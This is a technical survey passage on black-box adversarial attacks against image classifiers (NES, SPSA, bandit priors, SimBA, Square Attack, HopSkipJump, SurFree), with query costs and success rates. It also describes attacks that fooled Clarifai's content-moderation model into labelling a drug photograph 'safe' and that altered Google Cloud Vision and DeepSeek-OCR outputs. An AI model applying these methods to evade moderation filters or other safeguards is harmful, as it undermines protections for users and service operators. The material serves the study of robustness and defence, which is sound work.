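Bhagoji and colleagues split the input values at random into groups of eight. For each group, the attacker raises all eight values together, lowers them together, and divides the difference in loss by 2h and by 8. This gives the group's average slope, which the attacker uses for every member. The 784 values of an MNIST digit make 98 groups, so a round takes 196 queries instead of 1,568.

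The average has the wrong sign for many members of the group. If all slopes have the same size and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the eight slopes partly cancel, and the size of their sum averages about 2.2 times that of one slope. A sign step based on these sums achieves about 2.2/8, or 27%, of the increase in loss that perfect signs would give. An attacker who used the same 196 queries on 98 single pixels and left the rest unchanged would achieve 12.5%.

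In untargeted attacks, grouping made a single step much less successful, but taking many steps made up nearly all of the difference:

| Attack | MNIST queries | MNIST success | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, single values | 1,568 | 92.9% | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, groups of 8 | 196 | 61.5% | 768 | 66.8% |
| Many steps, single values | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 | 100% |
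| Many steps, groups of 8 | 8,000 | 98.4% | 7,680 | 99.0% |

Repetition helps because the attacker draws new groups at every step. If the other pixels in a group cause one pixel to move the wrong way, that pixel is grouped with different ones at the next step. Over many steps, the other pixels' effects tend to cancel, while the pixel's own slope keeps moving it in the same direction.

These 8,000 queries are a 96-fold saving over the lower of the two query counts for ZOO on MNIST, half the 192-fold saving that Bhagoji and colleagues claim.

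Grouping harms targeted attacks more. On MNIST, forty-step attacks succeeded on 73.8% of images with groups and 99.7% with single values. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 97.0% and 100%.

### Principal components

Instead of random groups, the attacker can test patterns that are common in real images. Principal component analysis takes a collection of images and finds the patterns of light and dark along which they vary most. Bhagoji and colleagues measured the slope along each of the top patterns, u₁ to uₘ, and added the patterns together in proportion to their slopes:

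g ≈ (g · u₁)u₁ + (g · u₂)u₂ + … + (g · uₘ)uₘ

A round takes 200 queries for MNIST, with 100 patterns, and 800 for CIFAR-10, with 400. The attacker also needs a set of images similar to the target's training data, which random grouping doesn't require.

In targeted attacks with many steps, principal components succeeded more often than groups on MNIST (96.2% against 73.8%) but less often on CIFAR-10 (81.0% against 97.0%), where they also produced larger alterations. One possible reason is that the attacker tests the same 400 components at every step. These cover only 13% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, so the attacker never measures the rest of the gradient, whereas new random groups eventually reach every part of it. The handwritten digits in MNIST vary in fewer ways, so 100 components may capture enough of the gradient.

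### A test on Clarifai

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried random grouping on Clarifai, a company that sells image classification online. Its model for detecting "not safe for work" pictures returned confidence scores that added up to 1, so they could take their logarithms and compute the same loss as on their own networks. They fooled the model on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), using about 200 queries and one minute per image.

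They also attacked Clarifai's content moderation model with a photograph of a drug and a syringe. The model had labelled it "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries and changes of up to 16 brightness levels per value, the model labelled it "safe" with a confidence of 0.67.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives Clarifai's price as at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the attack's 200 queries cost about 50 cents, while a million queries would cost $2,400.

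The success rate is uncertain because Bhagoji and colleagues tested only 21 images, which they chose themselves. Even if the images had been a random sample, 20 successes out of 21 would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 76%. The estimates must also have been rough, because an attacker with 197 queries can test at most 98 groups, and on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels each group would contain more than 1,500 values. Some of the success may therefore have come from the size of the changes rather than their direction.

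### Moving every value at random

An attacker can also move every value in every trial. In simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, the attacker draws a direction r in which each component is +1 or −1 at random. They measure the slope s along r with two queries and use s·rᵢ as the estimate for value i. Since s is the sum of all the slopes multiplied by their random signs, and rᵢ² is always 1,

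s · rᵢ = gᵢ + (the sum of gⱼ·rⱼ·rᵢ over all other values j)

The estimate is the slope the attacker wants plus an error made up of all the other slopes with random signs. The error averages out to zero over many random directions.

In the three-input model, four directions are enough to remove it completely:

| Direction (a, b, c) | Slope along it | Estimate for a | Estimate for b | Estimate for c |
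|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.2668 | 0.2668 | 0.2668 | 0.2668 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.0889 | 0.0889 | 0.0889 | −0.0889 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.6226 | 0.6226 | −0.6226 | 0.6226 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.4447 | 0.4447 | −0.4447 | −0.4447 |
| Average | | 0.3558 | −0.1779 | 0.0889 |

The direction (1, 1, 1) gives the wrong sign for b, and only (1, −1, 1) gets all three signs right. The averages over the four directions match the exact slopes, but computing them took eight queries, two more than testing the inputs one at a time.

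A single estimate is still useful, because a small enough step along it never lowers the loss. The estimate is s times r, so the slope along it is s², which can't be negative.

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, draws its directions from a bell curve, as Nesterov's method does, but uses central differences and averages over k directions:

ĝ = (1/2kh) · Σ [f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x − h·uᵢ)] · uᵢ

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the original loss averaged over random inputs near x. The smoothing can help where the loss has kinks or jumps.

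Ilyas and colleagues used NES with 50 queries, or 25 pairs, for each gradient estimate and used the signs of the estimate in projected gradient descent. They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 photographs, each with a random target class, and let each value change by at most 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the photographs with a median of 11,550 queries, about a fiftieth of what one full round of central differences takes.

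Bhagoji and colleagues compared SPSA with their own grouped attack at about the same number of queries. SPSA took around 4,000 steps, with one direction per step. It succeeded on 96.7% of MNIST digits and 88.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the grouped attack succeeded on 98.4% and 99.0%. They also found SPSA harder to tune. The grouped attack's average distortion was lower than SPSA's on MNIST (1.9 against 3.9) but higher on CIFAR-10 (80.5 against 44.4), although they say that their method has lower distortion than SPSA.

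### Do two queries replace a full round?

SPSA produces d estimates from two queries, but they are all the same measured number with different signs. Together they contain no more information than a single trial, so the two queries don't replace the 2d needed to test each value separately.

The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient shows how little that is. Take any d directions at right angles to one another. The squared cosines between the gradient and these directions always add up to 1, so a direction chosen at random has an average squared cosine of 1/d. With k random directions at right angles, the squared cosines add up to k/d on average. The best estimate that the attacker can build from those k measurements therefore has a cosine of about

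√(k/d)

Single-pixel directions are also at right angles to each other, so testing k random pixels gives the same cosine. For Inception-v3, 25 trials of either kind give a cosine of about 0.01.

NES does slightly worse because its directions aren't exactly at right angles to each other. Its cosine is about √(k/(k + d + 1)), which is almost the same as for exactly perpendicular directions when k is much smaller than d. When k equals d, the cosine is about 0.71, while testing every value once recovers the whole gradient.

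In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues asked whether a better calculation could estimate the gradient more accurately from the same measurements. They considered least squares, which here chooses the shortest gradient that fits all k measured slopes. If the attacker knows nothing else about the gradient, this estimate has the smallest variance of any that fits the measurements. They proved a bound on how much NES can differ from least squares and concluded that NES was already close to optimal.

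The bound is weak. For a gradient of length 1, it limits the difference between the two methods' dot products with the gradient to order √(k/d), but the least-squares dot product is only about k/d, which is smaller. The conclusion is still sound because, in hundreds of thousands of dimensions, a few random directions are so nearly at right angles that correcting for their overlap changes almost nothing.

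### Why random directions still help

Two gradient estimates with the same cosine similarity to the true gradient can have very different effects once the attacker takes only their signs. Testing k pixels gives precise slopes for those pixels and no information about the rest, while random directions give a weak estimate of the slope for every pixel. An L-infinity budget lets every pixel move by the full ε, so the attacker can use all of these weak estimates at once.

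The size of the advantage follows from the SPSA formula. Suppose that all d slopes have the same size m. In one trial, the error in each estimate is a sum of d − 1 terms of size m with random signs, which has a standard deviation of about m√d. Averaging over k trials reduces this to m√(d/k). The sign is wrong only if the error is larger than m and points the other way. When k is much smaller than d, the error follows a wide bell curve, and the chance of a correct sign is one half plus m times the height of the curve at its centre:

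q ≈ 1/2 + √(k/(2πd))

A step with a share q of correct signs has 2q − 1 of the full effect, so the gain is

√(2k/(πd))

The pixel-by-pixel attacker gets k signs right and leaves the other pixels alone, for a gain of k/d.

| Trials as a share of d | Random directions, L-infinity | Single pixels, L-infinity | Either, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 32% |

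With trials for 1% of the values, random directions are eight times as effective. This advantage disappears under an L2 budget, because the gain is then the cosine. Random groups are also perpendicular directions, so the formula applies to them too. With k/d at one eighth it gives 28%, close to the 27% calculated for groups of eight.

This makes the earlier partial-sign experiment more practical. To get 60% of the signs right on Inception-v3, an attacker would need about 17,000 random directions, or 34,000 queries, whereas testing a fifth of the pixels one by one takes 107,000 queries.

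The NES attack used far fewer queries per step than that. With 25 directions, about 50.4% of the signs are right and each step has 0.8% of the full effect. But the median attack took 231 steps, so it tried 5,775 directions. If the gradient had stayed the same, a single step based on all of these directions would have had about 12% of the full effect. The attack combines the directions by adding up its steps and by using momentum, which carries some of each update over to the next.

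Berahas and colleagues view random directions much less favourably. They prove that, for n variables, about 1,440n Gaussian directions are enough to keep the error below half of the gradient's length with a probability of 90%, while central differences need only n. The guarantee is cautious. With k random directions, the average squared error is (n + 1)/k times the squared length of the gradient, so about 4n directions keep the typical error to half of the gradient's length, which is still four times as many as testing each variable once. They conclude that random directions offer no theoretical or practical advantage for standard methods such as line search, which tries different step lengths along the estimated gradient.

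Their conclusion is consistent with the success of NES because they set a stricter standard than an attacker needs. With enough trials to test 1% of the values individually, the error in the NES estimate is about ten times as long as the gradient itself, but following the estimate's signs still gives 8% of the full effect. An attacker who needs an accurate gradient is better off testing the values one by one or using random directions at exact right angles to each other, which Berahas and colleagues show is just as accurate.

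### Using what the attacker already knows

Least squares is optimal only if every gradient is equally plausible, but the gradients of image classifiers have regular patterns. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues used two of these patterns as advance knowledge about the gradient, which they call a prior.

One prior is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the paths of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The similarity persisted even when a single step was as large as the perturbation typically allowed for the whole attack. An estimate from 50 queries has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the true gradient, so an attacker who starts again at every step discards information that is still mostly valid.

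The other prior is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. Ilyas and colleagues divided gradients into square tiles, replaced the slopes in each tile with their average, and found that the result still pointed in a direction similar to the original. The attacker can therefore estimate one slope for each colour in each tile. This resembles ZOO's search in a smaller noise image.

Using tiles of t by t pixels divides the number of unknowns by t², which multiplies the cosine from a given number of trials by t. But the tiled gradient only approximates the true one, so the result is also multiplied by c, the cosine between the two gradients. Tiling therefore helps if c is greater than 1/t. With tiles of 6 by 6 pixels, an Inception-v3 image has about 7,500 unknowns instead of 268,203, and tiling helps if c is above 0.17.

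To use both priors together, Ilyas and colleagues borrowed a method from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which the player learns only the result of the option chosen. The attacker keeps a running guess at the gradient and improves it in each round:

1. Draw a random direction and make two new guesses, one shifted along it and one shifted the opposite way.
2. Move the image slightly along each new guess and compare the two losses, which takes two queries.
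3. Shift the running guess towards the better one, by an amount that depends on the difference.
4. Take a step with the image along the running guess, and keep the guess for the next round.

With tiling, the guess has one value per tile and colour, and the attacker enlarges it to full size before adding it to the image.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the method with untargeted attacks on 10,000 photographs, using at most 10,000 queries for each. The results for Inception-v3 under an L-infinity budget were:

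| Attack | Average queries when successful | Failures | Average queries on images that NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandit, slow-change prior only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Bandit, both priors | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |

With the slow-change prior, the bandit method used 30% fewer queries than NES on the images where NES succeeded. Its average over all its successful attacks was slightly higher, at 1,781 queries compared with 1,735 for NES, because it also succeeded on harder images where NES failed.

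The same effect makes the full method's advantage look smaller than it is. If every failed attack used its whole allowance, NES spent about 3,570 queries per photograph and the bandit method with both priors spent about 1,530. Under an L2 budget, the failure rate fell from 34.4% with NES to 15.5% with the bandit method, and the average for successful attacks fell from 2,938 queries to 1,858. Ilyas and colleagues write that their method failed six times less often under L-infinity and three times less often under L2, but by their figures it failed about five times less often and two times less often.

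### Reusing old queries

The bandit method keeps a summary of what the attacker has learned, but an attacker can also keep the measurements themselves. In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026), Qiu, Hong and colleagues store the losses from the last few steps, along with the random seeds that generated the directions. At each new step, they compute the estimate from the old and new measurements, as if they had made all of them at the current input. Keeping four steps' worth gives four times as many directions for the same number of queries per step. If the gradient hadn't changed, this would roughly double the cosine.

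The input changes during an attack, so old measurements gradually stop describing the model's behavior near the current input. Qiu and colleagues prove an error bound that includes this drift. The drift term grows with the square of the step size and roughly with the square of the number of steps kept, so large steps or a long history can cancel the benefit of reusing measurements. They also show that reuse makes the constants in the number of steps smaller but doesn't change how that number grows with the accuracy required.

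They attacked a small MNIST network ten times with each method and counted the steps before the first success. A plain random-direction method took 1,629 steps on average. Their own method, which also estimates curvature, took 536 without reuse and 403 with it. Reuse therefore saved about a quarter of the steps, and most of the improvement came from other parts of the method. The runs varied a lot, with a spread of 610 steps for the plain method. The counts are also of steps rather than queries, so they translate directly into savings only where the methods use equally many queries per step. (Qiu and colleagues call the plain method "Vanilla ZOO", but it is Nesterov's method and not the ZOO attack by Chen and colleagues.)

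*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025), by Qiu and other colleagues, introduced this kind of reuse. In that paper, a version that estimates only the gradient reached its first success on an MNIST network 5.92 times as fast as the plain method, though the speed-up was smaller with a different rule for updating the image. In the 2026 comparison, the same version was only 3.03 times as fast, so the benefit depends heavily on the set-up.

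Berahas and colleagues describe a more careful form of reuse called linear interpolation. The attacker solves equations for the gradient using the current points and replaces only one or a few of them at each step. The directions to the remaining points must stay well spread, because errors grow quickly when two directions nearly coincide. ReLIZO, which is based on reusable linear interpolation, failed to complete the MNIST attack within the query limit in the 2025 comparison.

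### When the service returns only part of the scores

All of these estimates need a score that the attacker can compare between trials. Google Cloud Vision, an online service that labels photographs, returned only its top labels for each image. The number of labels varied, and their scores didn't add up to 1. Ilyas and colleagues wanted the service to label a photograph of skiers as "dog". They couldn't estimate the gradient of the "dog" score at the original photograph, because the service didn't return "dog" among its labels.

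They started from a photograph of a dog instead and alternated between two steps. They moved the image as close to the photograph of the skiers as they could while "dog" stayed on the list, then used NES to raise the "dog" score so that they could move the image closer again. The final image looked like the photograph of the skiers, and each value was within 0.1 of that photograph's. The service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, although it also returned "snow" with 84%.

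This was a single image, and Ilyas and colleagues give no query count for it. Their tests on Inception-v3 give a better idea of how many queries the attack needs. When the attacker saw only the winning class and its score, the same method succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 photographs, with a median of 49,624 queries, more than four times the 11,550 needed with all the scores.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, had even less to work with. They attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads an image of a page and writes out its text, and used only that text. Their attack loss measures how similar the new text is to the original:

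similarity = 2M / (length of the original + length of the new text)

Here M is the total length of the matching passages. If both texts have 10,000 characters and 9,000 of them match, the similarity is 0.9. The attacker tries to lower this similarity with the same random-direction formula as NES.

Each step used four directions, so it took eight queries for the trials and one to check the result. With 20 steps and one query of the original page, an attack took at most 181 queries. Sun and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels and counted an attack as successful if the similarity fell to 0.05 or less. No attack succeeded on any of the nine pages in their pilot test.

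The number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the accuracy of the estimate does. For a colour page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, all 80 directions in an attack would together be worth about 0.4% of a perfect sign step, even if the gradient never changed. The slope of the loss is also hard to estimate from differences, because the model's output text changes in jumps. If both images in a trial produce the same text, the estimated slope is zero. The attack also saves every image as a JPEG before submitting it, which can erase small trial perturbations.

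The attack did cause serious damage on a demonstration page outside the pilot test. The output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated the same passage, and the similarity fell to 0.057. Sun and colleagues hadn't yet run their comparisons with random noise and ordinary JPEG compression, so it isn't clear how much of this came from the estimated gradient. They also tried and failed to make the model write text they chose. In one attempt, the output shrank from 4,182 to 1,151 characters and never contained the phrase they wanted.

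## Can an attacker do without a gradient, or without scores?

An attacker who estimates gradients with NES submits dozens of slightly altered images, uses their scores to choose one step, and discards the images. An attacker using random search skips the estimate, makes a change large enough to belong in the finished adversarial example, and keeps it if the attack loss improves.

Random search still needs scores. An attacker who sees only labels has to find another number that varies gradually with the input, such as the distance to the point where the label changes.

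### SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced SimBA, a random search that takes fewer than 20 lines of code. The attacker first chooses a set of directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another (an orthonormal basis). The simplest set has one direction for each input value. The attack then repeats these steps until the label changes:

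1. Pick a random direction that the attack hasn't tried yet.
2. Add s times the direction to the image, where s is a fixed step size, and submit the result. If the correct class's score falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise, subtract s times the direction instead, and keep that change if the score falls.
4. If neither change helps, leave the image as it was.

In the earlier three-input model, p starts at 0.7685 and the attacker wants it below 0.5. With s = 0.35, raising a increases p to 0.870, so the attacker lowers a instead and gets 0.622. Raising b gives 0.537, so the attacker keeps that change. Raising c gives 0.581, so the attacker lowers c and gets 0.494, which changes the class. This takes six queries, including the one for the unchanged input, and ends at the same altered input as central differences did. Central differences took six queries to find the slopes and would have needed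 a seventh to check the result.

Because the directions are at right angles, the attacker knows in advance how large the alteration can become. After T accepted steps, it is a sum of T pieces, each of length s. By Pythagoras's theorem, its L2 size is

√(s² + s² + … + s²) = s·√T

Rejected directions add nothing to the perturbation's L2 norm. In the small model, the three accepted steps give a norm of 0.35 × √3, or 0.61. Halving s allows four times as many accepted steps within the same L2 budget.

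Guo and colleagues used s = 0.2, which is 51 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Rounding to whole levels hardly affects a change that large, but it would exceed an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

SimBA can add or subtract wave patterns instead of changing single pixels. The discrete cosine transform describes an image as a sum of these patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary gradually across the image, and high-frequency ones vary from pixel to pixel. In this version, called SimBA-DCT, the attacker starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds higher ones only after trying all of those. On ResNet-50, a step in one direction or its opposite lowered the correct class's score for 98% of the low-frequency directions that Guo and colleagues sampled, but for only 73% of the single-pixel ones.

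They tested both versions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared them with NES and the bandit method:

| Attack | Untargeted success | Average queries | Average L2 size | Targeted success | Average queries | Average L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, pixels | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 | 100% | 7,899 | 9.53 |
| SimBA-DCT | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 | 96.5% | 8,824 | 7.04 |
| NES | 85.4% | 28,174 | 8.27 | 98.7% | 20,614 | 11.39 |
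| Bandit, both priors | 80.5% | 5,251 | 5.00 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

For targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT needs more queries on average than the pixel version, but its median is lower, at 4,854 compared with 7,038. Searching low frequencies is faster on a typical photograph, but on some photographs it takes very many queries or fails, probably because no gradual pattern produces the target label. On the small images of CIFAR-10, targeted attacks averaged 322 queries with pixels and 353 with low frequencies, so the restriction didn't help.

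Guo and colleagues report 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, about what an attacker would expect if the first try works half the time. Their other figures suggest that the pixel attack needed more queries per update. An L2 size of 3.98 corresponds to about 400 accepted steps, but the attack averaged 1,665 queries, or about four per accepted step. Averages over a skewed distribution don't convert exactly, but many of the pixel trials must have failed in both directions.

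SimBA was also tested on Google Cloud Vision, where the goal was to remove all three of a photograph's original top labels by lowering the highest score among them. It succeeded on about 70% of 50 photographs within 5,000 queries per photograph. At $1.50 per thousand queries, 5,000 queries cost $7.50.

### Square Attack

SimBA never returns to a direction, so it can't undo a step that later turns out to be unhelpful. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) criticize this, and also that each SimBA step uses only a little of the perturbation budget. In their attack, every trial image uses nearly the whole budget, and later changes can overwrite earlier ones.

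Under an L-infinity budget ε, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by ε. In each later trial, the attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets the whole square to ε above or ε below the original image. If the margin falls, the attacker keeps the new square. Each trial takes one query. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 on a fixed schedule, for the same reason that gradient methods reduce their step size.

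The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer processes small square patches of the image. Suppose the patches are 3 by 3 pixels and the attacker may change 36 pixels. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete patches, a 4 by 9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3 by 12 strip contains 10. Scattered pixels would rarely fill even one patch. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that no other shape of the same area contains more patches than a square.

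Their experiments on ResNet-50 are consistent with this argument. With one random sign per colour, the attack averaged 339 queries when the changed pixels were scattered, 93 when they formed a rectangle and 73 when they formed a square. Giving every pixel in the square its own sign raised the average to 153.

The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries:

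| Network | Square Attack, failures | Average queries | Median queries | Bandit, failures | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 3.4% | 957 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 1.4% | 727 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 | 2.0% | 394 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the photographs, before any search. At this budget, the result reflects the network's sensitivity to stripes as much as the quality of the search.

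An L2 limit needs a different update, because a stronger change in one place leaves less room for change in the rest of the image. The attacker picks two square windows, erases the change in one and uses the freed allowance in the other. With an L2 limit of 5, Square Attack failed on 0.7% of photographs for ResNet-50, while SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7%. SimBA-DCT did better in its inventors' tests, partly because they let it run for up to 10,000 steps, which allows an L2 size of up to 20. On the photographs where Square Attack, SimBA-DCT and the bandit method all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA-DCT 563.

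### When does moving beat measuring?

Combining the trial with the move doesn't by itself save many queries. If the loss were linear, SimBA would need an average of 1.5 queries to move a value in the right direction, while a forward difference would find that direction with one.

In random search, as in GreedyPixel, the attacker also tests large changes exactly as they will appear in the finished image, so rounding and curvature do little harm. Each accepted change improves the starting point for the next trial, whereas an attacker using NES makes 50 queries before updating the image.

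In tests on ResNet-50, random search with scattered pixels and independent signs averaged 401 queries, compared with 727 for the bandit method. Using squares with one sign per colour reduced the average to 73. Replacing the gradient estimate with random search therefore cut queries by less than a factor of two, and choosing changes that suit the network cut them by a further factor of more than five. This division is only approximate because the random-search and bandit attacks also differ in other ways.

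Random search becomes less efficient as the image improves. Suppose each value has a right and a wrong side, and the attacker flips one value per trial. At the start, about half of the flips help. When 90% of the values are on the right side, only one flip in ten helps, and the attacker learns little from the others. A gradient estimate uses the size of every difference in the loss, even when a change makes the loss worse. An attacker who needs a very small alteration and can make enough queries for accurate estimates may therefore do better with a gradient.

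Gradient estimates also suit an attacker who can run many queries in parallel, because in random search each trial depends on whether the previous one succeeded. This advantage makes little difference for an attack of 73 queries, but it matters for one of several thousand.

Random search has no special advantage in theory. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, without a perturbation budget, a version of their attack with independent signs eventually reaches a point where a smooth loss is nearly flat. This resembles Nesterov's guarantee for random gradient estimates. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes random search and gradient estimation as the two common ways to attack a model that returns scores.

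### Turning labels into distances

Neither gradient estimation nor random search works directly when the model returns only labels. Suppose the three-input model returns only the class, 1 or 0. All six probes with h = 0.1 return 1, so every central difference is zero. Random search fails too, because no single small change changes the label.

A difference of labels is also useless at the boundary between classes, because the slope estimated from it depends on the probe step h and not on the model's true slope. If one probe returns 1 and the other 0, the estimate is 1/(2h), which is 5 for h = 0.1 and 5,000 for h = 0.0001.

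Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the label with a distance. For an original image x₀ and a direction θ, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x₀ + λ·θ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label

The attacker then searches for the direction with the shortest distance. A small change in direction usually changes the distance only slightly, so finite differences work again.

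In the three-input model, the boundary is where 2a − b + 0.5c equals zero, and the sum starts at 1.2. If the attacker only lowers a, the label changes after a distance of 0.6. Tilting the direction slightly towards raising b, from (−1, 0, 0) to (−1, 0.005, 0), shortens the distance to 0.5985. Dividing the change in distance by 0.005 gives a slope of −0.298, close to the exact −0.3. The slope is negative, so the attacker should tilt the direction further. The shortest distance in any direction is 0.524.

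Measuring one such distance takes several queries. The attacker first tests the old distance, 0.6, along the new direction. The label is wrong there, so the boundary must be closer. The attacker reduces the distance by 1%, to 0.594, and gets the original label back. The boundary therefore lies between 0.594 and 0.6, and binary search halves this gap with every further query. Reducing it from 0.006 to 0.00001 takes ten queries, so the whole measurement takes 12. If v is the old distance and the boundary has moved by less than 1%, the number is

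2 + log₂(0.01·v / tolerance), rounded up

The tolerance has to be small because the attacker needs the difference between two nearly equal distances, here only 0.0015. Dividing that difference by 0.005 also multiplies any error in it by 200, just as a small probe step magnifies rounding errors in scores.

Cheng and colleagues averaged 20 random directions for each gradient estimate. At 12 queries per distance, each estimate takes about 240 queries, and choosing the step length takes more. With access to scores, an attacker could compute 20 forward differences with 21 queries.

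Their attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it closer to the original. It always ends with a misclassified image, so the useful measure is how close that image is to the original. On ResNet-50, the average L2 distance over 100 photographs was 6.98 after 71,100 queries and 3.11 after 237,342. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack reached 1.94.

Attacks that measure the distance to the decision boundary also work on models with no useful gradient. Cheng and colleagues attacked gradient boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no tests. Such a model's score changes in jumps, so a small probe usually gives a slope of zero even when the attacker can see the score. The distance to the boundary can still vary gradually. On an MNIST model with 98.09% accuracy, the attack reached an average L2 distance of 0.61 with 5,125 queries.

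### Following the boundary

An earlier label-only method, Boundary Attack, walks at random from a misclassified image towards the original. It keeps a move if the label stays wrong and discards it otherwise. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, realised that the discarded moves also contain information. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Use binary search between the misclassified image and the original to find a point almost on the boundary.
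2. From that point, try many small random moves. Add together the moves that keep the label wrong and subtract those that restore it. The result estimates the gradient's direction.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and return to the first step.

The second step works only near the boundary, because further away every small move gives the same label. Near the boundary, about half of the small moves land on each side, so the label shows whether a move raised or lowered the margin.

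An attacker who knows only whether the margin rose or fell loses little accuracy in estimating the gradient. With k random directions, using only the signs of the slopes lowers the estimate's cosine with the true gradient from about √(k/d) to about √(2k/(πd)), which is 80% as large. The attacker can make up the difference with 57% more directions, each of which still takes one query. This assumes that the point is exactly on the boundary and that the boundary is nearly flat around it.

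The three label-only attacks reached these median L2 distances in untargeted attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | Distance differencing | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump did best at every budget. Boundary Attack had overtaken distance differencing by 20,000 queries, although Cheng and colleagues had found distance differencing, their own method, better on ImageNet at much larger budgets. Targeted attacks were harder, and HopSkipJump's median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries. One reason may be that targeted attacks start from a random photograph of the target class. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that a poor starting point can trap the search.

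Access to scores still saves an attacker many queries. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median L-infinity distance was 0.057, so it would have failed on more than half of the photographs if perturbations were limited to 0.05. Square Attack, which uses the scores, met that limit with an average of 73 queries on the same kind of network, though on different photographs.

While HopSkipJump is estimating a direction, the image gets no closer to the original. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer) avoids this delay by not estimating a gradient. It starts from a misclassified point on the boundary, at distance D from the original image. The attacker picks a random direction at right angles to the line between the two points and considers only the plane that contains that line and the chosen direction.

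If the boundary is a straight line in that plane, its closest point to the original lies on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current point, so the attacker tries points on this circle. If the diameter has length D, a point seen from the original at angle θ to this diameter is at distance D·cos θ from the original. A successful trial at 20 degrees therefore brings the image 6% closer. The attacker tries large angles first, on both sides, and refines a successful one by binary search. If every angle fails, the attacker picks a new direction.

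Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with three attacks that estimate gradients at the boundary. Two of them, GeoDA and QEBA, limit their random moves to low-frequency patterns. The table gives the share of 350 ImageNet photographs on which each attack got within an L2 distance of 10, using a ResNet-18 network:

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
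| 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |

The comparison with HopSkipJump somewhat favours SurFree, because HopSkipJump searched among all pixel patterns while SurFree gave preference to low-frequency ones. When SurFree also searched among all pixel patterns, its average distance after 1,000 queries rose from 10.2 to 17.2. GeoDA and QEBA are better comparisons, and SurFree's lead over them is much smaller at 2,000 queries than at 500.

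Estimating a gradient becomes worthwhile with more queries. QEBA overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 its average distance was 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for HopSkipJump. This fits the earlier argument that random search becomes less efficient as the image improves.

*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) reduced the number of queries further by adding a substitute model. The attacker computes several gradients on the substitute and uses the one that brings the image closest to the original while keeping the target's label wrong. When progress stalls, the attacker switches to HopSkipJump's gradient estimate. Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 38.4% of images with 100 queries and 82.0% with 1,000, compared with 1.2% and 60.5% for HopSkipJump at the same distortion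 limit. The gain depends on a good substitute, and Park and colleagues assume the attacker already has one that closely imitates the target.

In 2026, Javeri and colleagues still described label-only attacks as often less query-efficient than attacks that use scores, and they designed their defence for models that return scores.

### Words and other inputs without small steps

An attacker can treat an image as nearly continuous because brightness levels are so close together, but there are no such small steps between words. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker with access to the model's internals can compute a gradient for those numbers. A black-box attacker can submit only text, so they can't test an input a hundredth of the way from "good" to "decent".

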